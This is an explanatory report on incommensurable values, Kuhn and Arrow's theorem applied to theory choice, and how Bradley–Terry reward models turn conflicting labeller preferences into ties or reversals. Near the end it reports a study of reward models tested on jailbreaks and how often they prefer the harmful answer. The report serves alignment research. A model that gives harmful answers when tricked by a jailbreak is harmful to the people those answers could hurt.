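Broome's newer argument concerns a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's, who had to choose between staying with his mother in occupied France and joining the Free French Forces. Suppose he turns down a fairly safe journey to Britain in order to stay, then leaves the next day by a more dangerous route. Something seems to have gone wrong, because he could have had the safer journey. If staying and leaving were incomparable, each choice would be permissible and it would be hard to say what the mistake was. If "better" is vague, then on every way of making it precise he made at least one wrong choice, although it may not be definite which. The vagueness view therefore explains well why value leakage seems to be a fault, though the argument doesn't show that every hard choice is a matter of vagueness.

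### Filling the gap between two treatments

In Herlitz's example of two medical technologies, P scores 11.6 QALYs and Q scores 12, so a planner who maximizes QALYs must rank Q higher.

Herlitz considers describing each technology with two numbers instead, one for the gain in quality and one for the years of life added. P gets (1.6, 10) and Q gets (4, 8). P does better on length and Q on quality, so neither ranks above the other. The small-improvement test suggests that this may be right. If P added another six months of life, its single score would rise to 12.1 and put it ahead of Q. But a planner who couldn't decide between eight better years and ten worse ones might well find the choice just as hard with the extra six months.

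Two-part descriptions can also leave out clear rankings. A technology might add eight years and one day of life without improving its quality. It would beat Q on length, so the descriptions wouldn't rank the two, though Q is obviously better. Wang (2026), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, makes the same point with a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Each option is better in one respect, but the choice isn't hard. A planner therefore needs judgement as well as the two numbers to tell which unranked pairs are really incommensurable.

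Suppose that P and Q are incommensurable. The planner could still score them and try to respect every comparison that does hold. For example, Q must score higher than Q−, which is identical except that it adds one year less. Herlitz calls such a scoring *admissible* and argues that there will be too many admissible scorings. If A is better than B, and both are incommensurable with C, one admissible scoring puts C first and another puts it last. The values give no reason to prefer either scoring.

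If Q is A, Q− is B and P is C, three different weights on quality of life are enough to put P in every possible position relative to Q and Q−.

| Weight on quality | P | Q | Q− | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.8 | 10 | 9 | P, Q, Q− |
| 1 (the QALY total) | 11.6 | 12 | 11 | Q, P, Q− |
| 2 | 13.2 | 16 | 15 | Q, Q−, P |

P scores higher than Q when the weight is below about 0.83, and lower than Q− when the weight is above 1.25. If the planner's values narrow the weight only to between a half and two, they don't determine how P ranks against either option.

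None of these scorings contains a cycle. But two health boards with the same values and facts could adopt different rows and make opposite purchases, which is divergence. Each row also misrepresents the boards' values, because it ranks P and Q when those values do not. No method can remove this error from a complete ranking. Herlitz contrasts it with ordinary errors in QALYs, such as those caused by survey wording, which researchers can reduce with better methods.

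### Choosing arbitrary weights in public

A planner might accept all this and use QALYs anyway. If neither P nor Q is better, buying Q is not a mistake, and Herlitz grants that any admissible scoring would prevent value leakage. Countries similarly have to choose a side of the road to drive on, and nobody minds that the choice is arbitrary. If the planner publishes the weights, critics will also know what to argue against.

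Wang describes a project on liver transplants in the United States that comes close to this. Researchers simulated hundreds of rules for deciding how far a donated liver should travel. One rule scored each patient by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance. For every rule, they recorded deaths, differences in access between regions, transport distance, and how sick the recipients were. They could then reject any rule if another did better on some of these measures and equally well on the rest. They left the choice among the remaining rules to policymakers. Whichever rule they choose will rank patients by a single number, but policymakers can see which outcomes would be better under a different rule.

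Herlitz objects that a score gives the boards a reason to favour one option for "merely technical reasons". This seems a minor problem in a single purchase, but it could be more serious over many, because a fixed weight settles similar cases in the same direction. If quality of life always counts double, patients who would gain mainly extra years will keep losing to patients who would gain mainly comfort. Driving on the left, by contrast, doesn't repeatedly disadvantage the same people. The boards could spread the losses by tossing a coin for each hard choice, but that would expose them to leakage again.

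Public weights are therefore probably good enough when coordination matters, unless the losses keep falling on one group, which makes the weights harder to defend. Publishing them also helps less if officials present them as a measurement of what health is worth, since that hides that somebody chose them.

### From missing weights to missing rankings

*The Specification Trap* uses a similar view to criticize AI training. It starts from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's claim that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so there are no correct weights to discover. It concludes that no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. This conclusion doesn't follow from the lack of correct weights alone.

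A person can have no true weights for their values and still have a consistent score. Suppose a reviewer ranks replies by their weakest point. A reply with 9 for helpfulness and 1 for caution gets a 1, one with 1 and 9 also gets a 1, and one with 5 and 5 gets a 5. This ranking is complete and transitive, and a single score represents it, but no weighted average of helpfulness and caution does. If the weight on helpfulness is *w* and the weight on caution is 1 − *w*, the first reply scores 1 + 8*w*, the second scores 9 − 8*w*, and the balanced reply always scores 5. For the balanced reply to win, *w* would have to be both below and above 0.5.

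The lack of a common unit doesn't prevent comparison either. Chang, who uses "incommensurable" to mean that there is no such unit, points out that nobody can measure an apple pie and a lifetime's achievement on one scale of well-being, yet the achievement clearly contributes more. The argument in *The Specification Trap* therefore needs a further premise, that some options cannot be ranked against each other. Unless Regan is right, the small-improvement argument supplies that premise.

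Even if some values share no common scale, a utility function that combines them need not be inconsistent. The problem is that made-up weights add rankings that the values don't contain. *The Specification Trap* mentions violations of transitivity as one possible result, but those could come only from a system that changed its weights from case to case. A reward model with fixed scores ranks all options transitively, including those that the values leave unranked.

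The paper is more persuasive about hidden weights. One of its examples is *Constitutional AI*, in which developers write down principles, such as being helpful and harmless, and train a model to revise its replies to fit them. The principles don't specify how much harm to accept for a given amount of help. The model has to learn some balance in training, and even its designers can't read that balance off the network. This weakens the defence of arbitrary but public weights, because the developers can publish the principles but not the weights. The same is true of a reward model that learns its balance from labellers' choices.

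### Hard choices in AI training

Developers can avoid some of these problems by asking labellers a better question. According to Chang, every comparison needs a *covering consideration*, the respect in which one thing is better than another. A developer could therefore ask which reply does more good for the person who asked, instead of scoring helpfulness and harmlessness separately and adding the scores. Labellers can answer this without a common unit, just as people can rank the pie and the lifetime's achievement. The developer also doesn't have to choose a formula whose weights may fail on questions nobody anticipated.

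But the question doesn't help with pairs that are incommensurable even in that respect. Chang also allows that a covering consideration may be just a list of everything relevant. Each labeller then still has to balance the items on the list, and different labellers may balance them differently.

Forced choices between such pairs can mislead a reward model. In an example from Wang, someone chooses a holiday in Lisbon over one in Barcelona. She may have preferred Lisbon, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it after further thought, but the record of her choice is the same in each case. Arbitrary picks can also make a labeller's preferences look cyclic. She might pick *x* over *y*, *y* over *x+*, and *x+*, an improved version of *x*, over *x*, without ever preferring *x* to *y* or *y* to *x+*.

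Developers could add an "incommensurable" button to the form, but Wang doubts that many labellers could tell incommensurability from a tie or from their own uncertainty. The small-improvement test could identify ties, because a slight improvement to one reply ought to break them. It can't rule out uncertainty as easily, because someone who doesn't know which of two replies is better will often still not know after one has improved a little.

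Wang's main claim is that AI agents can't recognize hard choices because they are built to find the best option. This problem is separate from moral disagreement, since experts could agree completely about which values matter and still be certain that no single set of weights is correct. An agent with one fixed set would then rank options that all the experts regarded as unranked. The claim fits a self-driving car that picks its path by adding up weighted costs for safety, comfort and progress. Engineers set those weights by testing them in different driving scenarios, and according to Wang nobody claims that the weights express a defensible ethical judgement.

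The claim is less convincing for chatbots. A reward model ranks replies, not the options they discuss, so it can give its highest score to a reply saying that neither of two careers is better. Wang accepts that language models can describe a choice as hard, but treats this as playing the part of a decision-maker. That distinction matters when the system itself has to act, but someone who just wants advice may need only an accurate description of the choice.

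For agents that do act, Wang suggests using several reward models with slightly different weights and having the agent prefer one option to another only when every model scores it higher. All three weights in the table put Q above Q−, so the agent would prefer Q to Q−. They rank P and Q differently, and would still do so if P added another six months of life. The agent would therefore have no preference between P and Q both with and without the extra six months, and a single score can't produce that combination.

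Somebody still has to decide which weights to include. If the lowest weight on quality were 0.9 instead of 0.5, every scoring would put Q above P and the agent would no longer classify the choice as hard. Wang has not tested the idea, and it would probably make agents slower and more expensive. Once an agent recognizes a hard choice, it can ask a person or pick at random. Chang thinks it should stop and ask, but a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be useless and possibly dangerous.

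## The view that shared criteria do not settle how to combine them

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, argued that two scientists can agree on everything that makes a theory good and still prefer different theories, without either being irrational. He made the argument in a 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* and more fully in a 1977 essay. He thought scientists share five criteria: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem* (Gaertner, 2018) quotes a passage in which Kuhn imagines two people "fully committed to the same list of criteria" who still reach different conclusions.

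Scientists who share criteria sometimes disagree because a criterion is ambiguous. Copernicus's Sun-centred astronomy used more economical mathematics than Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy, but working out where a planet would appear took just as much labour. Whether Copernicus's theory was simpler therefore depends on what a scientist means by simplicity. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, suggests splitting simplicity into two criteria. This removes the ambiguity, but it worsens Kuhn's deeper problem, that the criteria come without weights, because scientists then have to decide how much each kind of simplicity counts.

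Kuhn thought the shared criteria rule out some choices. A theory that does worse than its rival on all five criteria is a bad choice under any sensible weights. But he thought many ways of combining the criteria would remain and nothing would single out one of them, which is why he said there is no neutral algorithm for choosing theories.

Kuhn was describing what this report calls divergence. It can occur even if each scientist can rank every pair of theories without hesitation, so it doesn't depend on the options being incommensurable. Kuhn concluded that value judgements are unavoidable in theory choice. So if valuing something includes deciding how much it counts, the scientists he describes share criteria but not all of their values.

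### Treating criteria as voters

Kuhn used "no algorithm" to mean that there are too many acceptable rules for combining criteria. Okasha draws on a theorem about voting to ask whether it could instead mean that there are no acceptable rules at all.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked how a society could turn its members' rankings of options into one overall ranking. Okasha replaces the members with criteria, so that one ranking orders theories by simplicity and another by accuracy. Arrow's four conditions then become conditions on a rule for combining criteria.

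- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule has to work however the criteria rank the options.
- *Unanimity*: an option that does better than another on every criterion ranks higher overall.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the overall order of two options depends only on how each criterion orders those two. (This is a different condition from the one about gambles that von Neumann and Morgenstern called independence.)
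- *Non-dictatorship*: no single criterion settles every comparison on which it has a preference, regardless of the others.

The rule must also produce a complete and transitive ranking. Arrow built this into his definition of a rule, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists it as a separate condition. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule that starts from rankings alone can meet all these requirements.

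The problem disappears when there are only two options, because majority rule then meets every condition. Most of Kuhn's own examples compared two theories, such as oxygen and phlogiston. But researchers often have to compare more than two, as with climate models.

### Why the conditions clash

The three medicine replies rank A, B, C on helpfulness; B, C, A on caution; and C, A, B on kindness. Majority rule over the criteria meets Arrow's four conditions, but it produces a cycle instead of a ranking.

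Any ranking of the three replies, unless it ties them all, must side with one criterion against the other two on at least one pair. For example, a rule that ranks them A, B, C puts A above C even though C is more cautious and kinder. Independence then requires the rule to put A above C whenever A is more helpful and C is more cautious and kinder, however small A's lead is and whatever B is like.

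Suppose B's scores are now 1 for helpfulness, 4 for caution and 8 for kindness. C, with 2, 5 and 9, beats B on everything, so by unanimity C ranks above B. A still ranks above C, so A must rank above B, even though B is more cautious than A (4 against 2) and kinder (8 against 5). The argument would also work if B were less cautious or less kind than A, so the rule must put A above B whenever A is more helpful. Repeating the argument with the other pairs shows that the more helpful option must always rank higher, which makes helpfulness a dictator.

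A three-way tie doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose the rule ties all three original replies, and C's scores then rise to 7, 10 and 9. A is still more helpful than C but less cautious and less kind, so by independence A and C still tie. A and B haven't changed, so they still tie too, and by transitivity B and C must also tie. But C now beats B on every criterion, so by unanimity C must rank above B.

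One response is to accept a dictator, a single criterion that takes priority over all the others. A strict empiricist might always prefer the theory that fits the data better and use simplicity only to break ties. Such a fixed order of priority meets all of Arrow's other conditions. Okasha rejects this rule for science because real data contain errors. A complicated curve can pass through every data point by following the errors, but it will then predict new data badly. The philosopher Marcel Weber would accept a different dictator, fruitfulness. Whichever criterion comes first, scientists still need to rank the rest, and Okasha sees no clear way to decide whether simplicity or scope should come next.

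### Adding information about the gaps

The economist Amartya Sen blamed the impossibility on how little information Arrow's rules can use. Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, calls this the most influential diagnosis. Because rankings leave out how much better one option is than another, Sen replaced each person's ranking with a number for each option and revised Arrow's conditions to match. In Sen's version, independence means that the order of two options depends only on the numbers given to those two.

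With criteria in place of people, a weighted sum meets the revised conditions:

$$S(x) = w_1s_1(x) + w_2s_2(x) + \dots + w_ns_n(x)$$

Here $s_i(x)$ is the score of option *x* on criterion *i*, and each weight $w_i$ is positive. If *x* scores higher than *y* on every criterion, every term in its sum is larger, so its sum is larger too. The order of *x* and *y* doesn't depend on any third option. No criterion is a dictator, because a large enough gap on another criterion can outweigh it. Like any scalar score, the sum gives a complete and transitive ranking.

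Measuring the gaps on each criterion separately isn't enough to justify this sum. Sen showed that the impossibility remains if each criterion has its own interval scale and the scales can't be compared. In that case, the reviewer who records kindness out of 100 hasn't changed any meaningful information, so the overall ranking should stay the same. But the sum can change the ranking, because it needs a common unit.

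There is a partial way around this when every criterion has a true zero and no negative scores. The economists Kai-yuen Tsui and John Weymark showed that acceptable rules then exist even if each criterion keeps its own unit, such as multiplying the scores. The products for A, B and C are 90, 108 and 90, so B wins. Recording kindness out of 100 multiplies all three products by ten, and B still wins. This works because percentage changes are comparable even when units aren't, so a 10% loss of helpfulness can be weighed against a 15% gain in kindness.

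But multiplying the scores makes sense only if a 0 means a complete absence of the quality, as a length of 0 means no length. A reviewer's 0 for caution probably does not mean that. If the form started caution at 10 instead of 0, the products would become 540, 228 and 270, and A would win.

Okasha found two rules in science that already use this kind of information. In Bayesian reasoning, a scientist multiplies a theory's prior probability (its plausibility before the evidence) by the probability of the evidence if the theory is true. A theory with a prior of 0.2 that gives the evidence a probability of 0.5 scores 0.1. This is higher than the 0.06 scored by a theory with a prior of 0.6 that gives the evidence a probability of 0.1. Ranks alone could not determine which theory scores higher, because each ranks first on one criterion.

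The other rule is the *Akaike criterion*, which statisticians use to choose between formulas for noisy data. A formula's score is the logarithm of the probability it gives the data, minus the number of adjustable constants in it. If a straight line with two constants has a log-probability of −20, and a parabola with three has −19.5, the line scores −22 and the parabola −22.5. The line scores higher because the parabola's better fit adds only 0.5, while its extra constant subtracts 1.

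Arrow's theorem is a threat to those who have only ranks. Sen avoids it by allowing comparable scores, but many rules then meet the revised conditions, so Kuhn's problem of how to choose among them remains. For example, the reviewer who multiplies scores could square the helpfulness score first, which would count it twice, and A would then win with 810 against 648 for B and 180 for C.

Supporters of the Bayesian and Akaike rules have arguments for combining their two criteria in a particular way. These arguments seem strongest where the criteria serve a further purpose. If statisticians value simplicity because it helps them predict new data, they can work out how much weight to give it. Evidence about patients' health could perhaps show how much weight to give caution and some kinds of helpfulness in medical advice. But people also want kindness for its own sake, so such evidence would not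 settle how much weight to give it.

### How much science can measure

The philosopher Jacob Stegenga accepts Okasha's use of Arrow's theorem but doubts that Sen's escape helps much. In *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (2015), a reply that shares Okasha's main title, he argues that scientists usually have only rankings. Scientists can measure a formula's simplicity by counting its constants, but when biologists in the 1940s debated whether genes were made of protein or DNA, neither theory had any constants to count. Okasha himself thinks that fruitfulness can only be ranked.

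Stegenga also finds the Bayesian example too convenient because it leaves out simplicity, scope and fruitfulness. Scientists might use these criteria to set the prior probabilities, but they would then need a rule for combining several criteria into one probability, and Arrow's theorem applies to that rule too. The same worry arises for any score that takes "overall quality" as an input, because somebody must already have combined the criteria to produce that input.

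Even accuracy has no single measure. Statisticians usually square the errors and add them up, but Stegenga points out that they could raise the errors to the fourth power instead. Suppose one theory misses each of four measurements by 2, and another misses one by 3 and gets the other three exactly right. The second theory has the smaller total error if the errors are squared (9 against 16), but the first does if they are raised to the fourth power (64 against 81).

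Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, replied that this last point concerns how to define accuracy, not whether its scale can be compared with others. He also corrected Stegenga's claim that two criteria must share a scale to be compared, since comparing percentages needs no shared scale. Otherwise the two largely agree. Sen's escape works for some choices between theories but not others, as Okasha had said from the start. Stegenga's examples suggest that it is unavailable for many of the large disputes that interested Kuhn.

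Grades offer a possible compromise. Gaertner and the philosopher Nicolas Wüthrich proposed grading theories on every criterion using the same scale. If "good" means the same level of merit for scope as for simplicity, the grades can be compared. Somebody still has to decide how much scope counts as "good", and that decision partly serves as a weight.

### Whether criteria can vote any way they like

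Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, argues that Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to choosing theories. Voters can change how they rank candidates, but it is harder to see how a ranking of theories by simplicity could change. If one theory is simpler than another, that is a fact about the two theories, and new data can't alter it. A rule for choosing theories therefore doesn't need to handle the reverse ranking, so Arrow's domain condition is too strong.

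Morreau uses a small model to show how many more cases an unrestricted rule has to handle than can arise. The model has seven theories and two criteria, simplicity and fit with the data. Allowing ties, there are 47,293 ways to rank seven things, so an unrestricted rule has to handle over 2.2 billion pairs of rankings. In the model, simplicity has only one possible ranking and there are 511 possible sets of data, so at most 511 pairs of rankings can arise.

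Okasha conceded that he had overlooked this, but replied that a smaller domain doesn't guarantee an acceptable rule. Mathematicians have proved versions of Arrow's theorem for many restricted domains. Nobody had shown whether an acceptable rule exists in Morreau's kind of case, where one criterion is fixed and the other can vary freely. Weymark then settled part of the question. If neither criterion allows ties, some rules do meet Arrow's remaining conditions, but in any set of three theories, a single criterion decides at least one pair by itself. Such a rule is better than one that lets a single criterion decide every pair, but it is hardly balanced.

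We also have reasons to consider more than one possible ranking. A scientist, for example, may not know in advance which theory is simpler. Nebel makes a similar point about well-being: even if a possible world could have only one value for a person, we may not know that value, so we may want a rule that can handle several possibilities.

A fixed set of facts can be enough to cause a cycle. Gaertner gives an engineering example in which designers compare four options on weight, power-to-weight ratio and cost. Three of the options rank *a*, *b*, *d* on weight, *b*, *d*, *a* on power-to-weight, and *d*, *a*, *b* on cost. The three medicine replies follow the same pattern, and majority rule produces a cycle on it even if no other rankings are possible.

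A result in Morreau's paper matters more for scoring than his objection does. A rule is *neutral* if it treats any two pairs of options alike whenever the criteria order them alike. Morreau proves that a neutral rule cannot both respect unanimity and avoid dictatorship if the options are so varied that every possible pattern of rankings occurs among some three of them. The variety can come from different options, so the result holds even if each criterion's ranking is fixed. He doubts that science as a whole needs a neutral rule, because simplicity may deserve more weight in physics than in ecology.

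By contrast, an institution that scores thousands of applications or chatbot replies usually wants a neutral rule, since treating two cases differently when they have the same marks looks unfair. It also sees a great variety of cases. So if its marks only rank cases on each criterion, Morreau's version of the theorem probably applies, even though Arrow's original might not.

### From missing units to inconsistent people

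Arrow's theorem has also become part of an argument about ordinary decisions. The psychologists Lukasz Walasek and Gordon Brown think that people have no common currency in which to compare their values. From this, Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, conclude that people's choices are bound to be inconsistent. (They call values "incommensurable" when there is no common scale for them, which is weaker than saying that two options cannot be ranked.)

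Walasek and Brown give the example of a university choosing between two candidates. One has an h-index (a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's work) of 62 and a teaching score of 4 out of 10. The other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching score of 7. If research and teaching have no common scale, it is meaningless to ask whether 22 points of h-index outweigh 3 points of teaching. The sizes of the gaps then don't help the university compare across criteria, so it might as well record only which candidate is better on each one. Walasek and Brown argue that people do this in everyday choices, and that Arrow's theorem then applies to them.

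They illustrate the result with apartments. One of their tables has the same cycle as the medicine replies. Another ranks three apartments on seven criteria, which fall into three patterns:

| Criteria | Apartment 1 | Apartment 2 | Apartment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, facilities, lighting | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Rent, parking | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Size, decoration | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Sum of all seven ranks | 13 | 14 | 15 |

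The lowest sum is best, so Apartment 1 comes first and Apartment 3 comes last. If somebody else rents Apartment 2, the remaining apartments have to be ranked again, and Apartment 3 now beats Apartment 1 with a sum of 10 against 11. Their order has reversed, although nothing about either apartment has changed.

Walasek and Brown call such reversals and cycles "an inevitable consequence of incommensurability". This claim is stronger than Arrow's theorem. Arrow proved that a rule must give up at least one of his requirements, and only some ways of doing so make choices inconsistent.

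| Rule | What it gives up | Can it cycle? | Can a third option reverse a pair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of criteria, pair by pair | A transitive ranking | Yes | No |
| Adding ranks | Independence | No | Yes |
| Fixed order of priority | Non-dictatorship | No | No |
| Weighted sum of fixed scores | The limit to rankings alone | No | No |

Someone who always chooses the apartment with the best location, and looks at rent only to break ties, chooses consistently without converting location and rent to a common unit. A single score can even represent this kind of ranking. With whole-number scores out of 10, a reviewer who puts helpfulness first and caution second could add a hundredth of the caution score to the helpfulness score. The replies would get 9.02, 6.09 and 2.05, and caution would matter only between equally helpful replies.

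Walasek and Brown discuss such rules and accept that people use them. They may underrate these rules as an exception to the theorem because they describe non-dictatorship as giving every vote the same weight. Arrow's condition requires only that no criterion always wins, so it allows very unequal weights. They also mention that information beyond ranks would allow other rules. Their argument therefore supports the narrower claim that people who try to balance three or more options using only ranks will sometimes produce cycles or reversals.

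Walasek and Brown point out that if no higher value exists for comparing location with rent, nothing in a person's values determines which should take priority. Two people with the same criteria could adopt opposite orders and choose different apartments every time. Like made-up weights, a fixed order of priorities keeps one person's choices consistent but still allows the divergence that Kuhn described.

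Walasek and Brown admit it is hard to prove that people lack a common currency for their values, but argue that its absence would explain a lot. For example, the amount people will pay to avoid pain depends strongly on how much money they have available, which would be odd if they could convert pain and money into units of utility. On their account, a reversal may mean only that a different value has become relevant, as when a thirsty person prefers sorbet and later, when hungry, prefers fries. They expect that many laboratory reversals would disappear if experimenters told people which value to use, such as battery life when choosing a phone, but they offer this only as a thought experiment.

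The explanation is plausible, but it limits what the theorem can add, because inconsistent choices can't count as a successful prediction of the theory if they are also the main evidence that people lack a common currency. More direct evidence comes from experiments that Walasek and Brown describe, in which people chose between apartments that differed in rent and distance from the city centre. Some participants had the option of saying they couldn't compare two apartments, and they chose it almost 20% of the time, mostly where they would otherwise have said they were indifferent. So people who answer "indifferent" may mean that they can't compare the options, though this could be because they are unsure of their preferences rather than because they lack a common scale.

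### What happens when measurement succeeds

The obvious response to having only ranks is to look for better measures. Many philosophers add that the people a measure affects should help make any value judgements in its design. The UK's Office for National Statistics did something like this when it asked the public "What matters to you?" before choosing measures of well-being. Ohnesorge (2025), in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, thinks this assumes too much freedom in designing measures. People can define well-being in many ways, but some of those definitions may not lead to a scale on which the gaps between scores are meaningful.

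His example is the size of earthquakes. Early scientists used *intensity* scales such as Rossi–Forel, which had ten levels based on signs that ranged from seismograph readings to "general panic". Maps made from residents' reports showed where shaking was worst, which helped people decide where and how to build. But there was no reason to think the step from level 3 to 5 was the same size as the step from 6 to 8. The signs also didn't always rise together, so one earthquake could get different levels at the same place depending on which sign an observer used.

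Seismologists eventually found a quantity with meaningful gaps, the *seismic moment*:

$$M_0 = \text{rigidity of the rock} \times \text{area of the slip} \times \text{distance slipped}$$

Instruments in different regions give consistent values for an earthquake's magnitude, and scientists have used magnitude to learn about the Earth's interior. But each earthquake has a single magnitude, while residents care about the shaking where they live. In this century, seismologists returned to intensity scales, which are based on people's reports, to make progress in reducing earthquake risk. Ohnesorge concludes that measuring something successfully will often mean redefining it, and that the new quantity may not serve the values that motivated the measurement.

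Ohnesorge says this happens "frequently", but one case can't show that. He does point out that supporters of the other view have no clear success to cite, since it is still disputed whether well-being or mental health can be measured on a scale with meaningful gaps. His argument is also about measuring a single attribute, and agreeing on a scale for each attribute doesn't settle how to weight them. A government that knows an earthquake's moment still has to decide how much to spend on stronger buildings and how much on hospitals.

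The argument is more troubling for anyone who hopes to use Sen's escape. A chatbot developer could replace reviewers' marks for helpfulness with the number of minutes a user saves. Minutes have a true zero and equal gaps, so two developers who used them would agree about how far apart the replies were. But a reply that saves time by leaving out a warning would score better under the new measure, and the reviewers may never have meant to include that kind of time saving in "helpful".

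## What a reward model does with conflicting preferences

A reward model learns only from choices between pairs of replies, and Arrow's theorem implies that any rule that starts from rankings alone must violate at least one of the theorem's fairness conditions. Which conditions Bradley–Terry training violates depends on how it picks the scores.

### Matching the wins

Suppose labellers compare replies *i* and *j* a total of $n_{ij}$ times and choose *i* in $w_{ij}$ of them. Any set of scores gives each of these choices a probability, and multiplying the probabilities together gives the *likelihood* of the data. Minimizing the average loss is the same as maximizing the likelihood, or its logarithm:

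$$\log L = \sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij} \log \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

If we raise the score of reply *i* slightly, log *L* changes at a rate equal to the number of comparisons *i* won minus the number the scores predicted it would win. If *i* won more often than predicted, a higher score improves the fit. If it won less often, a lower score does. At the best fit neither change helps, so for every reply

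$$\sum_j w_{ij} = \sum_j n_{ij}\,\sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

Each reply's total predicted wins equal its total observed wins, but the scores can still be wrong about every pair as long as the errors cancel out for each reply.

A best fit exists unless some group of replies wins every comparison against the rest, in which case training would push the two groups' scores apart without limit. The derivation also assumes that each reply can get any score. A neural network can't assign scores that freely, because it computes them from the replies' features.

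### A cycle becomes a tie

In the medicine example, a third of the labellers judge by helpfulness, a third by caution and a third by kindness. Suppose they make 90 comparisons of each pair. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 60 to 30, so each reply wins 90 of its 180 comparisons. If all three have the same score, the formula predicts that each reply wins 45 comparisons in each pairing, or 90 in total, so equal scores are the best fit. The reward model therefore predicts 50% for every pair, although the labellers chose the winning reply 67% of the time.

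Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) use the same percentages in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* to show why no set of scores can reproduce them. For the model to predict that 67% prefer A to B, A must score 0.69 more than B. Likewise, B must score 0.69 more than C, and C must score 0.69 more than A. These gaps add up to 2.08, but they have to add up to zero because they start and end at A's score.

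So training erases the cycle. Equal scores give the language model no reason to change how often it writes each reply, but they hide the fact that every labeller has a firm ranking. The tie also depends on which pairs the labellers compare. If the developers never collect comparisons between C and A, scores can fit the other two pairs perfectly, with A 0.69 above B and B 0.69 above C. The reward model then predicts that 80% of labellers prefer A to C, when only a third do. If the developers leave out A and B instead, B comes first, and if they leave out B and C, C does. The same labellers can therefore produce three different winners, even though each set of scores is consistent.

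### A third reply can reverse the other two

Preferences can conflict without forming a cycle. Suppose 60% of labellers rank three replies X, Y, Z and 40% rank them Y, Z, X. A majority prefers X to each of the others, and everybody prefers Y to Z. With 100 comparisons of each pair, Y wins 140, X wins 120 and Z wins 40. The reward model that best fits these results gives Y a score of 1.55, X 1.24 and Z 0, so it ranks Y above X even though most labellers prefer X to Y.

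| Pair | Labellers who prefer the first | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 60% | 42% |
| Y over Z | 100% | 82% |
| Z over X | 40% | 22% |

Every prediction in the table is about 18 points too low. The errors form a cycle because each reply's predicted total must match its actual total. If the model underestimates how often X beats Y, it must overestimate how often X beats Z by the same amount.

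Without Z in the data, X scores 0.41 more than Y, and the model correctly predicts that 60% prefer X to Y. Adding a fourth reply, W, can reverse the order again, for example if the 60% place W between X and Y and the 40% place it last.

| Replies compared | Wins for X | Wins for Y | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y | 60 | 40 | X |
| X, Y, Z | 120 | 140 | Y |
| X, Y, Z, W | 220 | 180 | X |

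The ranking also depends on how often labellers see each pair. With only X, Y and Z in the data, Y comes first if labellers compare X and Y with Z more than half as often as they compare them with each other. Below half, X comes first.

A trained reward model doesn't reverse its ranking of X and Y when Z is added to the replies it is scoring. The reversal happens during training, and users see it when two reward models that learned from the same people, but from different pools of replies, rank X and Y in opposite orders.

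Y has some appeal as a compromise, because nobody ranks it last, while 40% rank X last. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, describe the same pattern with five people choosing a colour and call the result counterintuitive. The argument for Y would be stronger if it didn't depend on which options are in the pool. Showing Z to the 40% doesn't change how they feel about X and Y.

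### The Borda count

Ranking options by their total wins is an old voting rule, the *Borda count*. In 2023, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that Bradley–Terry training ranks replies by this rule. Their theorem assumes unlimited data, uniformly random pairs, a model that can give each reply any score, and a small penalty on large scores so that a best fit always exists. One reply then scores higher than another exactly when it has a higher average chance of beating the other replies.

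At the best fit, each reply's predicted wins equal its observed wins. When labellers compare all pairs equally often, a reply with a higher score has more predicted wins, so ranking replies by score gives the same order as ranking them by observed wins.

Siththaranjan and colleagues study *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects a labeller's choice but isn't available to the reward model, such as who the labeller is or what criterion she used. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from customers who mostly have high incomes. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose 80% of customers lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% gain 10. Mentioning it helps by 1.2 units on average, but 80% of customers prefer the response that leaves it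 out.

Another test used artificial data. Each option had a value between 0 and 1, but options above 0.8 were worth either double that value or nothing, with equal chances. These options were still the best on average, but they won only about half of their comparisons. The learned scores closely followed how often each option won rather than its average value.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method, whatever formula it uses, can always recover the order of average benefits from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Training does get the order right if labellers' differences act like random noise with the same distribution for every reply. Careless mistakes might roughly meet that condition, but the disagreement in the Pell Grant example does not, because the labellers who differ have a reason to.

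Labellers can also gain by lying. In the example with X, Y and Z, the 60% who prefer X could pretend to rank Z above Y. Y's wins then fall to 80 and Z's rise to 100, while X still has 120 and comes first.

Different criteria can produce conflicting preferences, just as different labellers can. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which some comparisons record which reply is more helpful and others which is less harmful. They tested the models on *jailbreaks*, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

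| Comparisons used in training | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Picks the more helpful reply to harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model had no information about which criterion a comparison was based on. It scored the harmful answer higher about a quarter of the time, probably because that answer was often the more helpful one. These results fit the theorem but aren't a strict test of it, since almost any way of averaging two criteria would produce intermediate results.

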